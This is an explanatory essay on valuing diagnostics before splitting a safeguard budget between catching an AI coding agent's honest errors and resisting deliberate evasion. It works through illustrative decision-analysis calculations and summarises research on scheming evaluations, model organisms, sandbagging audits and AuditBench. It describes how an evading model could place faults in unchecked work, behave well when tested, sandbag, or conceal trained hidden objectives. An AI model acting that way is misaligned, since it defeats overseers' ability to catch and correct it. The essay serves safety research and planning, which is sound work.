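# What it is worth to know whether an AI model is misaligned before choosing safeguards

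## Two kinds of failure and the value of finding out which to expect

A company that deploys an AI model has to choose safeguards before anyone knows for certain how the model will fail. Suppose a software firm uses a capable coding agent, an AI system that writes, tests and submits changes to software with little supervision. The firm has a fixed budget for safeguards. It can spend the money on catching mistakes, which the agent will certainly make, or on measures that would hold even if the agent were evading the firm's checks, which it may never do. It can also spend part of the money studying the agent before deciding. The firm can use decision analysis, a body of methods for choosing under uncertainty, to estimate the value of that study, which may be large or zero depending on the circumstances.

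Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developer wanted. The aspect of misalignment that matters most when choosing safeguards is whether the model's failures depend on the checks around it.

### The same fault from different causes

Suppose the agent submits a login page with a security flaw that would let an attacker read customers' records. The flaw may be an honest error, which is a failure that does not depend on whether anyone is checking. Or it may be deliberate evasion, in which the model takes account of the checks and acts to escape them. "Deliberate" here means that the location of the faults changes when the location of the checks changes. It does not imply anything about what, if anything, the model experiences.

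Most work on insecure code from AI systems assumes that the flaws are honest mistakes. *PRECEPT* (2026), a paper on how coding agents can learn from their own security failures, starts from an agent that tries to meet its task's requirements but gets security wrong. The agent may lack the relevant knowledge, overlook it, misapply it, or apply it so strictly that the program rejects valid input. The paper assumes the agent's good intent rather than demonstrating it, though the assumption is probably right for most of today's faults. But an insecure login page looks the same whether the flaw was a mistake or deliberate, so nobody can tell the cause from the code.

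The presence of a security hole also does little to show whether an agent is misaligned or just careless. Evidence separates two explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one of them, and holes are common in code from ordinary models. In the tests behind Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) averaged 56% on security tasks and other models 51%. Veracode sells security testing and has an interest in gloomy figures, but the figures would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. If ordinary models fail more than four in ten security tasks, an insecure login page is about what the firm should expect from an agent that is merely careless.

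In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-source Chinese model. With a neutral prompt, the model produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail with no bearing on the task. A second language model graded the code, and it was accurate on 91% of the 85 responses that a human also scored. CrowdStrike did not have the information to establish a cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, though an engineer who saw only the pattern might well suspect sabotage. CrowdStrike tentatively attributed the pattern to a side effect of political training, which may have taught the model to associate certain words with bad things and to behave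 badly when they appear.

By the definitions above, this counts as honest error as far as anyone knows, because the flaws varied with the wording of the prompt and nothing in the tests tied them to whether anyone was checking. "Honest" is a loose label that covers causes a developer would find alarming, but it is still the useful one for choosing safeguards. A test suite with neutral prompts would miss the extra flaws, but random spot checks on real work would encounter them at the rate they occurred.

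That last assurance fails against deliberate evasion. Suppose reviewers read a random tenth of the agent's changes and spot every flaw in what they read. If the flaws are honest errors, the reviewers will find about a tenth of them and can multiply by ten to estimate the total. A model that deliberately evades review can save its faults for work that nobody checks. If it can tell which work that is, the reviewers will find nothing and estimate zero. Drawing the sample only after the agent has submitted its work makes evasion harder, because the model can't know which changes will be checked. But it can still commit very few faults, in places where one is enough to do the damage, and a one-in-ten check misses a single fault nine times in ten. Reading every change would solve this if reviewers really did spot every flaw, but few firms could afford enough reviewers. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib,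 Banik and Jadliwala, 2026), a large study of security weaknesses in code that agents submitted, warns that the risks can outpace the capacity of human reviewers.

Inspectors of other kinds have long had this problem. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces a branch of game theory to the arms-control questions of the 1960s, with later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Inspection needed its own theory because ordinary statistics treats the unknown as a state of nature, like the weather, while the inspector's unknown is a strategic choice by somebody who knows that inspections happen. This difference is clear in Rothenstein and Zamir's work on an inspector who checks an operator for environmental violations.

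Both sorts of unknown are present in the coding agent. Its type, meaning whether it fails by honest error or by deliberate evasion, is something like a state of nature, because training has settled it by the time the firm asks. Where an evader puts its faults is a strategic choice that shifts with the safeguards. Treating type as having only two values is a simplification, since an evader will also make honest mistakes, and a model might evade checks in one kind of work but not in another. But the simplification still captures what the firm most needs to know, which is whether its checks will keep working once the model takes them into account.

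### Two kinds of safeguard

Error-catching safeguards are measures that work against honest errors, such as spot checks, automatic test suites and repeated sampling. In repeated sampling, the firm runs the same task several times and looks for disagreement between the answers, expecting that a slip in one run will often be absent from the next.

Evasion-resistant safeguards are meant to hold even if the model tries to get round them. The firm might run the agent on a machine with no internet access, or restrict it to changing one project and give it no passwords for live systems. Banks use both kinds of safeguard with their staff. They count the tills every evening, which mostly turns up mistakes, and they do not give every clerk the combination to the vault.

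The choice between error-catching and evasion-resistant spending is harder when the overlap between them is low. The overlap is how well a unit of evasion-resistant spending also catches honest errors, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as well as error-catching spending does). Isolation raises the overlap because it stops an agent from wiping a customer database, whether by accident or on purpose. It does nothing about the hole in the login page, which leaves the isolated machine as part of the product. If the overlap were 1, the firm could put everything into evasion-resistant measures without losing any protection against honest errors, and it would not need to know the agent's type. If it were 0, any money moved to those measures would stop helping against honest errors. A firm would have to estimate the overlap for its own safeguards and its own work. The measure also leaves out whatever ordinary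 review might do against a clumsy evader.

### Ways of finding out

A diagnostic is any evaluation, interpretability method or other study that a developer uses to learn a model's type.

Evaluations are the most familiar method. The developer gives the model tasks or places it in constructed situations and scores what it does, for instance by giving it an easy opportunity to hide a failed test and counting how often it does so. Evaluations are fairly cheap and easy to repeat, and they measure behaviour directly. However, they cover only the situations the developer thought to construct, and a model might behave differently when tested.

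Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. When a language model processes text, it produces large arrays of numbers, and researchers look in them for patterns that correspond to particular concepts or intentions. This could help detect misalignment because researchers need not take the model's outward behaviour at face value, though it is hard to know what a pattern means.

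Model organisms, named after the fruit flies and mice used in biology, are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test diagnostics and fixes on them. They help estimate how often a given diagnostic detects a flaw that is certainly there, though they reveal nothing directly about the firm's own agent. Without such an estimate, the firm cannot know how much weight to put on a clean result.

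### What finding out is worth

The method for valuing such studies comes from Harvard Business School, where Raiffa and Schlaifer set it out systematically in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They claimed little credit for the parts, and said the odds were better than even that any particular formula in the book had already been published somewhere. Robert Schlaifer had trained as a classical Greek scholar and had never taken a statistics course when the school asked him to teach one. According to Raiffa's *Decision Analysis* (2002), Schlaifer read the standard works on statistics and concluded that they were wrong to separate the study of uncertainty from the decisions it was supposed to serve.

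Raiffa drew the standard problem for students as a tree with four moves. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, sees its result, chooses an action, and then learns the truth. For the firm, the experiment is a diagnostic (or none), the action is splitting the safeguard budget, and the truth is the agent's type, which the firm may learn only from what goes wrong.

A prior probability is the probability a decision-maker assigns to something before seeing new evidence, and a posterior probability is the one they assign after taking that evidence into account. For example, the firm might think its agent is unlikely to be an evader, then run an evaluation that flags the agent, and now consider it considerably more likely. The size of the increase depends on how often the evaluation flags evaders and how often it flags models that aren't evaders.

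The value of information is how much learning something before deciding reduces expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the value of learning the type with certainty. No diagnostic can be worth more than that, so the EVPI is the most the firm should pay for one. The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the value of a particular, imperfect diagnostic, which the firm calculates in advance by averaging over the possible results. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would pay a little for a perfect forecast (EVPI) and less for the one on the radio (EVSI). Neither forecast is worth anything to someone who would carry the umbrella regardless.

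Information that could not change a decision is worth nothing. Raiffa and Schlaifer illustrate this central rule with a choice among three actions. If learning the truth would not change the original choice, the value of learning it is exactly zero, and the same is true of an experimental result that leaves the choice unchanged. A firm that will isolate its agent whatever the evaluations show gains nothing from them in deciding whether to isolate it. The evaluations may still help with other decisions, for instance whether to retrain or withdraw the model, so the rule can be applied only after someone has specified which decisions are open. And where a firm can divide its budget finely, many results will shift the division slightly, so the value of a weak diagnostic is more often small than zero.

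Conversely, the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* state as a basic theorem that if a decision can wait, and a free experiment might change it, then waiting for the result is strictly better. Both conditions are hard for an AI developer to meet, because an agent already at work can do damage during the study, and diagnostics come out of the same budget as the safeguards.

Costs and benefits also need a common unit before they can be compared. Raiffa and Schlaifer imagine a clinic director who is choosing between an old drug and a new one, and who measures both the benefit of the better drug and the cost of further trials in patients cured. The firm can measure the cost of diagnostics in money, but it also has to put a price on a leak of customers' records, and people will disagree about that price. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* notes that these methods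 are well established in health economics and fit any problem that can be stated as a decision under uncertainty.

The input that causes most trouble is the prior. Raiffa and Schlaifer insist that when evidence is costly and there is only one chance to collect it, the decision whether to gather any, and how much, must depend critically on the prior. Nobody has a long record of known evaders to count, so the firm's prior will be somebody's judgement, and experience with such judgements is mixed. Around 1961, Raiffa, Schlaifer and their students collected probability estimates from working experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. Those experts were estimating quantities in their own fields, so people guessing the type of a new AI model seem unlikely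 to do better. Raiffa recalled that the statistician Jimmy Savage answered "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void" to the complaint that it was wrong to build so much logic on such poor inputs.

### Four views of what to do

People who accept this whole framework can still disagree about how the firm should spend its money. Some would pay for diagnostics before committing most of the budget, because the right safeguards for one type of model are largely wasted on the other. Others would put evasion-resistant measures in place before knowing which type the firm has, arguing that an evader could do the greater harm and might pass any test the firm can devise. Those who would spend on honest errors reply that such errors are certain, frequent and already costing money, while evasion in the firm's own agent remains a conjecture. Still others would limit what the model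 can affect, keeping it away from anything where a failure of either kind would be expensive, so that the firm has less need to know which kind it faces.

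## Calculating the value of information and the split of a safeguard budget

Each of the four views is a guess about a few quantities, mainly how likely evasion is and how much more damage it would do than honest error. Once the firm puts numbers on its own guesses, it can calculate how to split its budget and how much to pay for a diagnostic.

Write d for the decision (here, a way of splitting the budget), t for the agent's type, and L(d, t) for the loss when the firm chooses d and the type is t. E stands for an average weighted by probability, and "min" means the value at the best available d. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, give the definition of EVPI that goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer:

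EVPI = min E[L(d, t)] − E[min L(d, t)]

The two terms differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. In "min E" the firm picks one split and has to live with it whatever the type turns out to be. In "E[min]" it learns the type, picks the best split for that type, and only then averages, because it can't yet say which type it will learn about. For an imperfect diagnostic with result s, the firm chooses after seeing s, using probabilities updated on that result:

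EVSI = min E[L(d, t)] − E[min E[L(d, t) | s]]

The outer average in the last term runs over the possible results. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a simple example in which two states are equally likely and the decision-maker wins 1 for naming the right one. A signal that is right with probability q is worth q − 1/2, so one that is right three times in four is worth a quarter of the prize, and a perfect one is worth half.

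### The best split in an illustrative case

The firm's problem has the same form, but more is at stake. Suppose it has a budget of 10 units and spends x on error-catching safeguards and y on evasion-resistant ones. The numbers here and below are illustrative, not measured.

- Loss if the agent makes honest errors: 100·exp(−0.3x)
- Loss if the agent is an evader: 1000·exp(−0.3y)

Because the loss falls exponentially, each further unit of spending removes about 26% of the remaining loss. If the agent makes honest errors, the first unit spent on catching errors prevents 26 units of loss, and the tenth prevents less than 2. Evasion-resistant spending does nothing about honest errors in this example, and this lack of overlap makes the choice between the two kinds of spending as stark as possible.

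If p is the probability that the agent is an evader, the expected loss is

(1 − p)·100·exp(−0.3x) + p·1000·exp(−0.3y)

Now move a sliver of money from x to y. The honest-error term rises at 0.3 times its own size, and the evasion term falls at 0.3 times its own size. If the terms differ, the firm gains by moving money towards the larger one, so at the best split they must be equal. Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives

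y − x = (1/0.3)·ln(10p/(1 − p))

Since x and y add up to 10, y is 5 plus half of this difference. The firm should spend about 1.2 units on evasion-resistant safeguards if p is 1%, 5.2 if p is 10%, and 8.8 if p is 50%. Each tenfold rise in the odds of evasion moves about 3.8 units from catching errors to resisting evasion. The formula holds for p between roughly 0.5% and 67%. The firm should spend the whole budget on catching errors if p is below that range, and on resisting evasion if p is above it.

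The split is exactly even when p is 1/11, or about 9%, because the two expected losses are then equal. With no safeguards, honest errors would cost 100 with probability 10/11 and evasion would cost 1,000 with probability 1/11, an expected loss of about 91 in each case. A unit of money removes the same proportion of either loss, so the firm has no reason to favour one over the other. Someone who thinks half the budget is too much to spend on evasion, given odds of ten to one against it, has to dispute the probability, the size of the losses or the effectiveness of the safeguards.

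### What certainty would be worth

If the firm knew that its agent made only honest errors, it would put all ten units into catching them and expect a loss of 100·exp(−3), or about 5.0. If it knew that the agent was an evader, it would put all ten into evasion-resistant measures and expect a loss of about 49.8. At p = 10%, the expected loss with this information is 0.9 × 5.0 + 0.1 × 49.8, or about 9.5. Without it, the best split leaves an expected loss of 42.3. The EVPI is the difference between these two losses, which is 32.9 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

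| Probability of an evader | Best evasion-resistant spending | Expected loss, type unknown | Expected loss, type known | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 14.0 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| 10% | 5.2 | 42.3 | 9.5 | 32.9 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 70.6 | 27.4 | 43.2 |

About half of this value comes from learning that the agent is an evader, and the rest from learning that it is not. At p = 10%, if the agent is an evader, the uninformed split leaves a loss of 212, against 50 with full knowledge. That saving of 162 has a one in ten chance of arising, so it contributes about 16. If the agent makes honest errors, the uninformed split leaves a loss of 23.5, against 5.0 with full knowledge. This saving of 18.5 is much smaller but nine times as likely, so it contributes about 17. It arises because the firm can free the money it would otherwise have spent guarding against an evader.

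The EVPI in this illustration peaks at about 46.6, when p is near 35%. It is low when the firm is already nearly sure of the model's type, because the firm then has little to learn.

### What an imperfect test would be worth

No real diagnostic gives certainty. Suppose the firm can run one that flags 80% of evaders (its sensitivity) and 10% of other agents (its false-positive rate). If 100 of 1,000 agents are evaders, the test flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900 agents. Of the 170 flagged agents, 80 are evaders, so a flag raises the probability that an agent is an evader from 10% to 47%. Of the 830 agents not flagged, 20 are evaders, so a clean result lowers the probability to 2.4%.

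Given these posteriors, the formula for the split allocates 8.6 units to evasion-resistant safeguards after a flag and 2.7 after a clean result. The firm's expected loss is 70.4 in the first case and 21.6 in the second. A flag comes up 17% of the time, so the firm's expected loss before it sees the result is 0.17 × 70.4 + 0.83 × 21.6 = 29.9. The EVSI is 42.3 − 29.9 = 12.4, so this test, which many people would call quite good, captures about 38% of the value of certainty.

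Reacting to a flag saves the firm about 42, because the expected loss after a flag is 70.4 if the firm changes its split and 112 if it keeps the old one. The test has not made things worse, even though 70.4 is higher than the 42.3 expected before the test. Reacting to a clean result saves only 6.4, but clean results are much more common. Weighted by how often they occur, flags contribute 7.1 of the 12.4 total and clean results 5.3.

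Whether the firm should buy the test depends on its cost and on whether the money comes out of the safeguard budget. If the money comes from elsewhere, the firm subtracts the cost from the EVSI, with both in the same unit, to get what Jackson and colleagues call the expected net benefit of sampling. The test is then worth buying if it costs less than 12.4 loss units. If the money comes out of the ten units, the firm has to recalculate the expected loss with a smaller budget. A test that costs one unit leaves nine for safeguards and an expected loss of 34.8, well below the 42.3 expected without the test. A test that costs three units leaves an expected loss of about 47, which is worse than not testing. Testing and not testing give the same expected loss when the test costs about 2.3 units, nearly a quarter of the budget.

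By the same calculation, a perfect test would be worth up to 5.0 units. This expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is quick to work out and rules out any diagnostic that costs more, but it can't show that a less expensive one is worth buying. The three-unit test costs less than the EVPI but is still a bad purchase, because it is worth less than its price.

### What moves the answer

The prior has the largest effect on the test's value, as Raiffa and Schlaifer warned. With its accuracy unchanged, the test is worth 3.6 at p = 1% and 15.7 at p = 50%. Below about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,600, it is worth nothing, because even a flagged agent would be so unlikely to be an evader that the firm would still spend its whole budget on catching errors. The test is also worth nothing above 90%, because a clean result would not lower the probability enough for the firm to move any money.

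In this illustration, underestimating the prior raises the firm's expected loss more than overestimating it does. If the firm acts on 1% when its evidence supports 10%, its expected loss is about 77 instead of 42. If it acts on 10% when its evidence supports 1%, its expected loss is about 25 instead of 14. A firm that is unsure which of the two figures to use therefore does better with the higher one. This follows from the tenfold difference in the losses and would not hold for every pair of numbers.

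The ratio of the losses matters as much as the odds, because the formula multiplies them. If the loss from an evader would be 10,000 instead of 1,000, the best evasion-resistant spending at p = 10% rises from 5.2 to 9.0 units. If the loss would be only 100, the same as from honest errors, it falls to 1.3. In general, if the loss from an evader would be R times the loss from honest errors, the budget splits evenly at p = 1/(1 + R). Two people who agree that evasion has a 1% chance can therefore choose different budgets, since someone who expects it to cause a hundred times the loss of honest errors will spend about half the budget on resisting it, while someone who expects equal losses will spend nothing on that.

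A more accurate test is also worth more. Halving the proportion of evaders it misses, from 20% to 10%, raises the EVSI from 12.4 to 16.9. Halving the false-positive rate, from 10% to 5%, raises it from 12.4 to 15.4. If the two improvements cost the same and a firm can afford only one, it should choose the one that catches more evaders.

### Whether the money can still move

The figure of 12.4 rests on the strong assumption that the firm can still reallocate its whole budget when the result arrives. Suppose it has already committed four units to each kind of safeguard, having hired the reviewers and built the isolated machines, and has two units left. After a flag, it would like to spend 8.6 units on evasion-resistant measures but can spend only 6. The value of the test falls from 12.4 to 7.0, and the value of certainty falls from 32.9 to 10.9. More extreme results call for larger reallocations,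 so a rigid budget most reduces the value of the best diagnostics. If no money can be moved, neither the test nor certainty is worth anything. A developer also might not act on the finding even when it could.

Safeguards may also come in packages that the firm can't divide finely. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) studies how the options open to a decision-maker change the value of information. Its first example is a doctor treating an injured hand, who can either do nothing or apply a cast. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, any information helps. But once an insurer agrees to cover a conservative treatment of stretching and exercises, information that shifts the doctor's beliefs only slightly is worthless, because the conservative treatment remains the best choice.

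A firm that must choose among three ready-made packages is in the doctor's position. Suppose one package spends the whole budget on error-catching safeguards, one spends it all on evasion-resistant safeguards, and one splits it evenly. With the illustrative losses, the even split is the best package for any p between about 2% and 31%. If p starts at 10%, a flag would still move the firm to the all-evasion-resistant package, but a clean result would lower p only to 2.4%, so the firm would keep the even split. The test would be worth 6.9, all of it from the cases where it flags the model.

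Whitmeyer proves that removing options can't make information more valuable for every prior and every source of information at once, except in trivial cases where the options removed, or all the options left, were never worth choosing. Removing options can still make information more valuable at a particular prior. Suppose the firm had to put all ten units into one kind of safeguard. At p = 10% it would choose evasion-resistant measures and expect a loss of 95, and learning the type would reduce that loss by 85.5. That is more than twice what certainty is worth to a firm that can split its budget, because the all-or-nothing firm's uninformed choice is so poor. Splitting the budget is a partial substitute for learning the type, so a firm that hedges well has less to gain from any diagnostic. A large value of information may therefore be a sign of bad options.

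### When one test is better than another

The firm may have several diagnostics to choose from but no agreed prior or loss figures with which to compute an EVSI for each. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) developed a ranking that does not depend on them, building on a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if, for any decision, it can achieve every pattern of losses that the other can. Everyone would therefore find it at least as good as the other, whatever they believed and stood to lose.

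Blackwell's theorem makes it possible to check whether one test is at least as good as another for every decision by comparing only the tests. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this works because someone with the better signal can always imitate the worse one by throwing information away. Suppose an assistant copies down the results of the firm's test and gets a random quarter of them wrong. In the copied results, sensitivity falls from 80% to 65% and the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 30%. Anyone holding the original results could reproduce this by scrambling them, so the original test must be at least as good for every purpose. Economists call the scrambled version a garbling. Garbling pulls the posteriors back towards the prior, here to 19% after a flag and 5% after a clean result, and the EVSI at p = 10% falls by more than three-quarters,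 from 12.4 to 2.7.

In 1951 Blackwell could prove only for two possible states that being useful for every decision is equivalent to being able to imitate. Sherman and Stein then established the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new and more general proof. The firm needs only the two-state case, where tests can be compared entirely by their two kinds of error, missed evaders and false alarms, and a test that makes fewer of both is better for everybody.

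Two tests are hard to rank when one misses fewer evaders and the other raises fewer false alarms. Compare the firm's test with a more sensitive one that catches 95% of evaders but also flags 30% of other models. Neither test's results can be reproduced by adding noise to the other's. At p = 10% the more sensitive test is worth 11.8, slightly less than the original's 12.4, but at p = 50% it is worth 18.7 against 15.7. Two firms with different priors could therefore each be right to buy a different test. *Weighted Garbling* (2024), which proposes a more permissive ranking, describes Blackwell's as "quite demanding" and notes that many experiments are not comparable under it. To choose between such tests, the firm has to use its own prior and losses.

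Blackwell's order implies that two results are always at least as informative as one, since the firm can ignore the extra result, but they need not be worth more. In an exercise by Liang, someone must guess between two equally likely states using a signal that is right 75% of the time. A second reading adds nothing, because one that agrees with the first leaves the guess unchanged, and one that disagrees returns the odds to even, where either guess is as good. The firm does gain from a second reading because it can shift its budget by degrees. A second run of its test at p = 10% adds 8.1 to the EVSI, on top of the 12.4 from the first, provided that the two runs err independently. Independence is unlikely when the same evaluation is run on the same agent, since whatever led to a missed evader the first time will often do so again.

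### Two types, known losses and indifference to risk

The illustration leaves out the honest errors an evader would also make. Adding the loss from these errors barely changes the split at p = 10%, which becomes exactly even. It also lowers the EVPI from 32.9 to 26.0, because a firm that knew it had an evader would still need to spend something on catching honest errors. The firm might also face a type of failure it has not thought of. This problem is harder to fix, because a calculation over two types cannot put a value on discovering a third.

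The loss curves are an even bigger assumption. Nobody has measured how quickly evasion-resistant spending reduces the harm from an evader, and the rate of 0.3 is just a convenient number. If the rate were half that, 0.15, the best amount to spend on evasion-resistant measures at p = 10% would hardly change, going from 5.2 to 5.4 units. Weaker measures achieve less per unit, but they also leave more loss to remove, and here the two effects nearly cancel. The expected loss would rise from 42 to 67, however, so the firm could split its budget roughly right and still be badly wrong about how safe it was.

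If the firm is unsure of a loss figure, it can also calculate what learning that figure would be worth. Jackson and colleagues use a measure called the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the expected fall in loss from learning one unknown exactly while the rest stay uncertain. They applied it to estimates of HIV prevalence among men in London who have sex with men, to find which gaps in the data contributed most to the uncertainty. Suppose the firm's figure of 1,000 for an evader is the average of two equally likely values, 100 and 1,900. Finding out which is right, without learning anything about the agent's type, would be worth about 6.5 at p = 10%. That is half the value of the diagnostic, and the firm might get it by spending a week working out what an evader could reach.

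Averaging losses also assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, so that a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 is no worse than a certain loss of 100. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost 1,000 would prefer the certain loss. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) notes that the most a decision-maker would pay for perfect information generally does not equal the gain in expected utility from having it. Whitmeyer finds that greater risk aversion has an ambiguous effect on the value of information, so a cautious firm can't assume that it should pay more for a diagnostic than the amounts calculated above.

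All of this assumes that the firm will use the agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers the earlier choice of whether to delegate to an AI system at all, in which the person delegating weighs the system's possible misalignment against its superior ability under uncertainty. Adding that choice to the illustration would give the diagnostic another use, since a flag might lead the firm to withdraw the agent. The firm would then avoid the 70.4 altogether but lose the value of the agent's work. The calculation would also have to change if the agent could recognise the test and behave well during it, because the 80% sensitivity would no longer be a fixed property of the test.

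## The case for finding out first: evaluations, interpretability and model organisms

The case for paying for diagnosis before committing the safeguard budget starts with the fact that safeguards are specialised. In the illustration, which uses invented numbers, a firm that gives evasion a 10% chance does best to split its budget almost evenly, so about half the money is wasted whichever type the agent is. With the same budget and safeguards, the firm can do better only by finding out the agent's type first.

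Diagnosis also costs less per project when a firm uses one model for many projects. The firm has to hire reviewers and set up isolated machines for each project, but it can test the model once and use the result for all of them. If it runs the agent on ten projects like the one in the illustration, the test that was worth 12.4 is worth 124 and costs the same. This assumes the agent is of the same type in all ten projects, which would be false if it evaded checks only in some kinds of work. If the assumption holds, the case for diagnosis is strongest for the developer of a model that thousands of firms use, since they could all use one study to set their budgets.

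Knowing what is wrong with a model may also let its developer train the fault away, whereas containing an evader costs money for as long as the firm uses it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, and hopes developers will alternate between interpretability and training, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working.

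### What each kind of study teaches

Evaluations and interpretability give evidence about the particular model that a firm wants to use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, developed evaluations for scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests across frontier models, the most capable models of the time. Such a result is hard to dismiss because the models did behave that way, at least in those situations. It is harder to interpret a test that finds no scheming. Amodei compares judging a model by its outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but is unreliable.

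Amodei thinks interpretability can do better because it can work like a test set, the data that developers keep out of training so that it remains a fair test. Ordinary alignment training may reward a model for appearing aligned, which makes the appearance weak evidence. The model's internal computations remain good evidence as long as nobody trains on them. He therefore advises great caution about doing so in production models. He also advises against consulting the scan too many times in one production run, because each correction based on the results indirectly trains the model a little on the test. If he is right, a diagnostic becomes less reliable with use, and the firm should take that into account when deciding whether to use it.

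Researchers use model organisms to calibrate these signals. In its research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, credits the term "model organisms of misalignment" to Evan Hubinger and co-authors in 2023. At that time nobody had a good natural example of a model that tricked its developers, so researchers set out to create some. *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers (IDSS)*, a 2025 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that relying on natural examples is a problem because schemers are hard to catch, hard to catch again, and hard to collect in any number or variety. Redwood's partial solution is to build weak schemers, which are easier to catch and experiment on, and to keep improving detection and prevention methods by testing them on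 these models.

Model organisms also bear on the prior, because researchers who try to produce an evader learn how much training it takes. If it takes thousands of explicit demonstrations, evasion looks unlikely to arise by accident, but it looks more likely if a little training is enough. UK AISI cites one worrying result, in which researchers trained models on narrow sets of bad behaviour, such as code full of bugs, and the models then misbehaved in many other areas. This falls short of evasion, but it shows that training can produce faults nobody intended.

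This kind of knowledge can be valuable. Suppose the firm's 10% is the average of two equally likely base rates, 1% and 19%. Finding out which is right would be worth about 7.6 in the illustration, more than half as much as testing the agent, even though the firm would learn nothing specific to its own agent. Real experiments would not settle the rate so neatly, so 7.6 is an upper limit.

### The value of knowing how good a test is

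The diagnostic's calculated value of 12.4 assumes that its sensitivity is known, but a firm can't look this figure up. Suppose the firm thinks the sensitivity is equally likely to be 80% or 10%, with a false-positive rate of 10% in either case. At 10% sensitivity, the test flags evaders as often as other agents, so the result carries no information.

For a single run, the firm has to use the average sensitivity of 45%. A flag then raises the probability of an evader only to 33%, and a clean result lowers it only to 6.4%. The firm shifts its money less after either result than it would with a test known to be good, and the test is worth about 3.6 instead of 12.4.

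Now suppose the firm can first commission a model-organism study that will establish how sensitive the test is. Half the time, the firm learns that the test is good, runs it and gains 12.4. The other half, it learns that the test is useless and doesn't run it. The average gain is 6.2, so the study adds about 2.6 before anyone has examined the agent. That figure leaves out the money saved by not running a useless test in half the cases.

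The study is worth more to a firm that would otherwise have trusted the 80% figure. If the true sensitivity is 10%, that firm's expected loss is about 56, compared with 42 if it had never tested, because it removes its evasion-resistant measures in response to uninformative clean results. If 80% and 10% are equally likely, its expected loss is 43, so a firm that overrates its test can end up slightly worse off than one with no test.

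### What blind audits have found

Several groups have tried to measure how well auditors do by holding blind audits, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a form of score-seeking and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. Amodei recalls that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

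Three out of four is a hit rate of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, and all the teams were looking for the same flaw. The exercise also gives no false-positive rate, because the teams' task was to work out what was wrong with a flawed model. Without that rate, we can't tell how useful the test is. In the illustration, a test with a 75% hit rate is worth 10.7 if it wrongly flags 10% of other agents, 1.4 if it wrongly flags half of them, and nothing if it wrongly flags 75%.

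*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from benign ones. A sandbagging model conceals its true capabilities, for instance by doing worse on a test than it could, which is close to what a model trying to evade detection would do. In an exercise led by UK AISI, one team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, two of which had harmless quirks that might arouse suspicion, such as frequent double negatives. A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal numbers.

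They caught one of the two sandbaggers, wrongly flagged all three benign models, and recommended the other sandbagger as the only model fit to deploy. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one benign model, but lost confidence in their original catch. That left them again with one of the two sandbaggers caught, and with two of the three benign models wrongly flagged.

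These results give a sensitivity of 50% in both phases and a false-positive rate of 100% in the first and 67% in the second. The figures are too unreliable to use in a formula. Taken literally, a clean result in the first phase would prove that a model was sandbagging, since no benign model received one. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (five of them from a practice round) and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. Still, a capable team spent 160 hours on five models and did worse than guessing, which should worry anyone who plans to base a budget on a similar audit.

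One detail of the game supports the case for calibration. The probes would have led the team to somewhat better predictions in the first phase, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Auditors may not use an accurate tool if they don't know how accurate it is, and they could learn when to trust it by testing it on models with known flaws. The team also ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues judge that a few more training runs would probably have let the team catch the second sandbagger and clear another benign model, though they made this judgment after the answers were revealed.

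AuditBench is a much larger exercise, with an AI agent in place of the human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and some faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers also trained all of them not to confess. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each version and listed ten suspected behaviours. The researchers did 16 runs for each version with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right.

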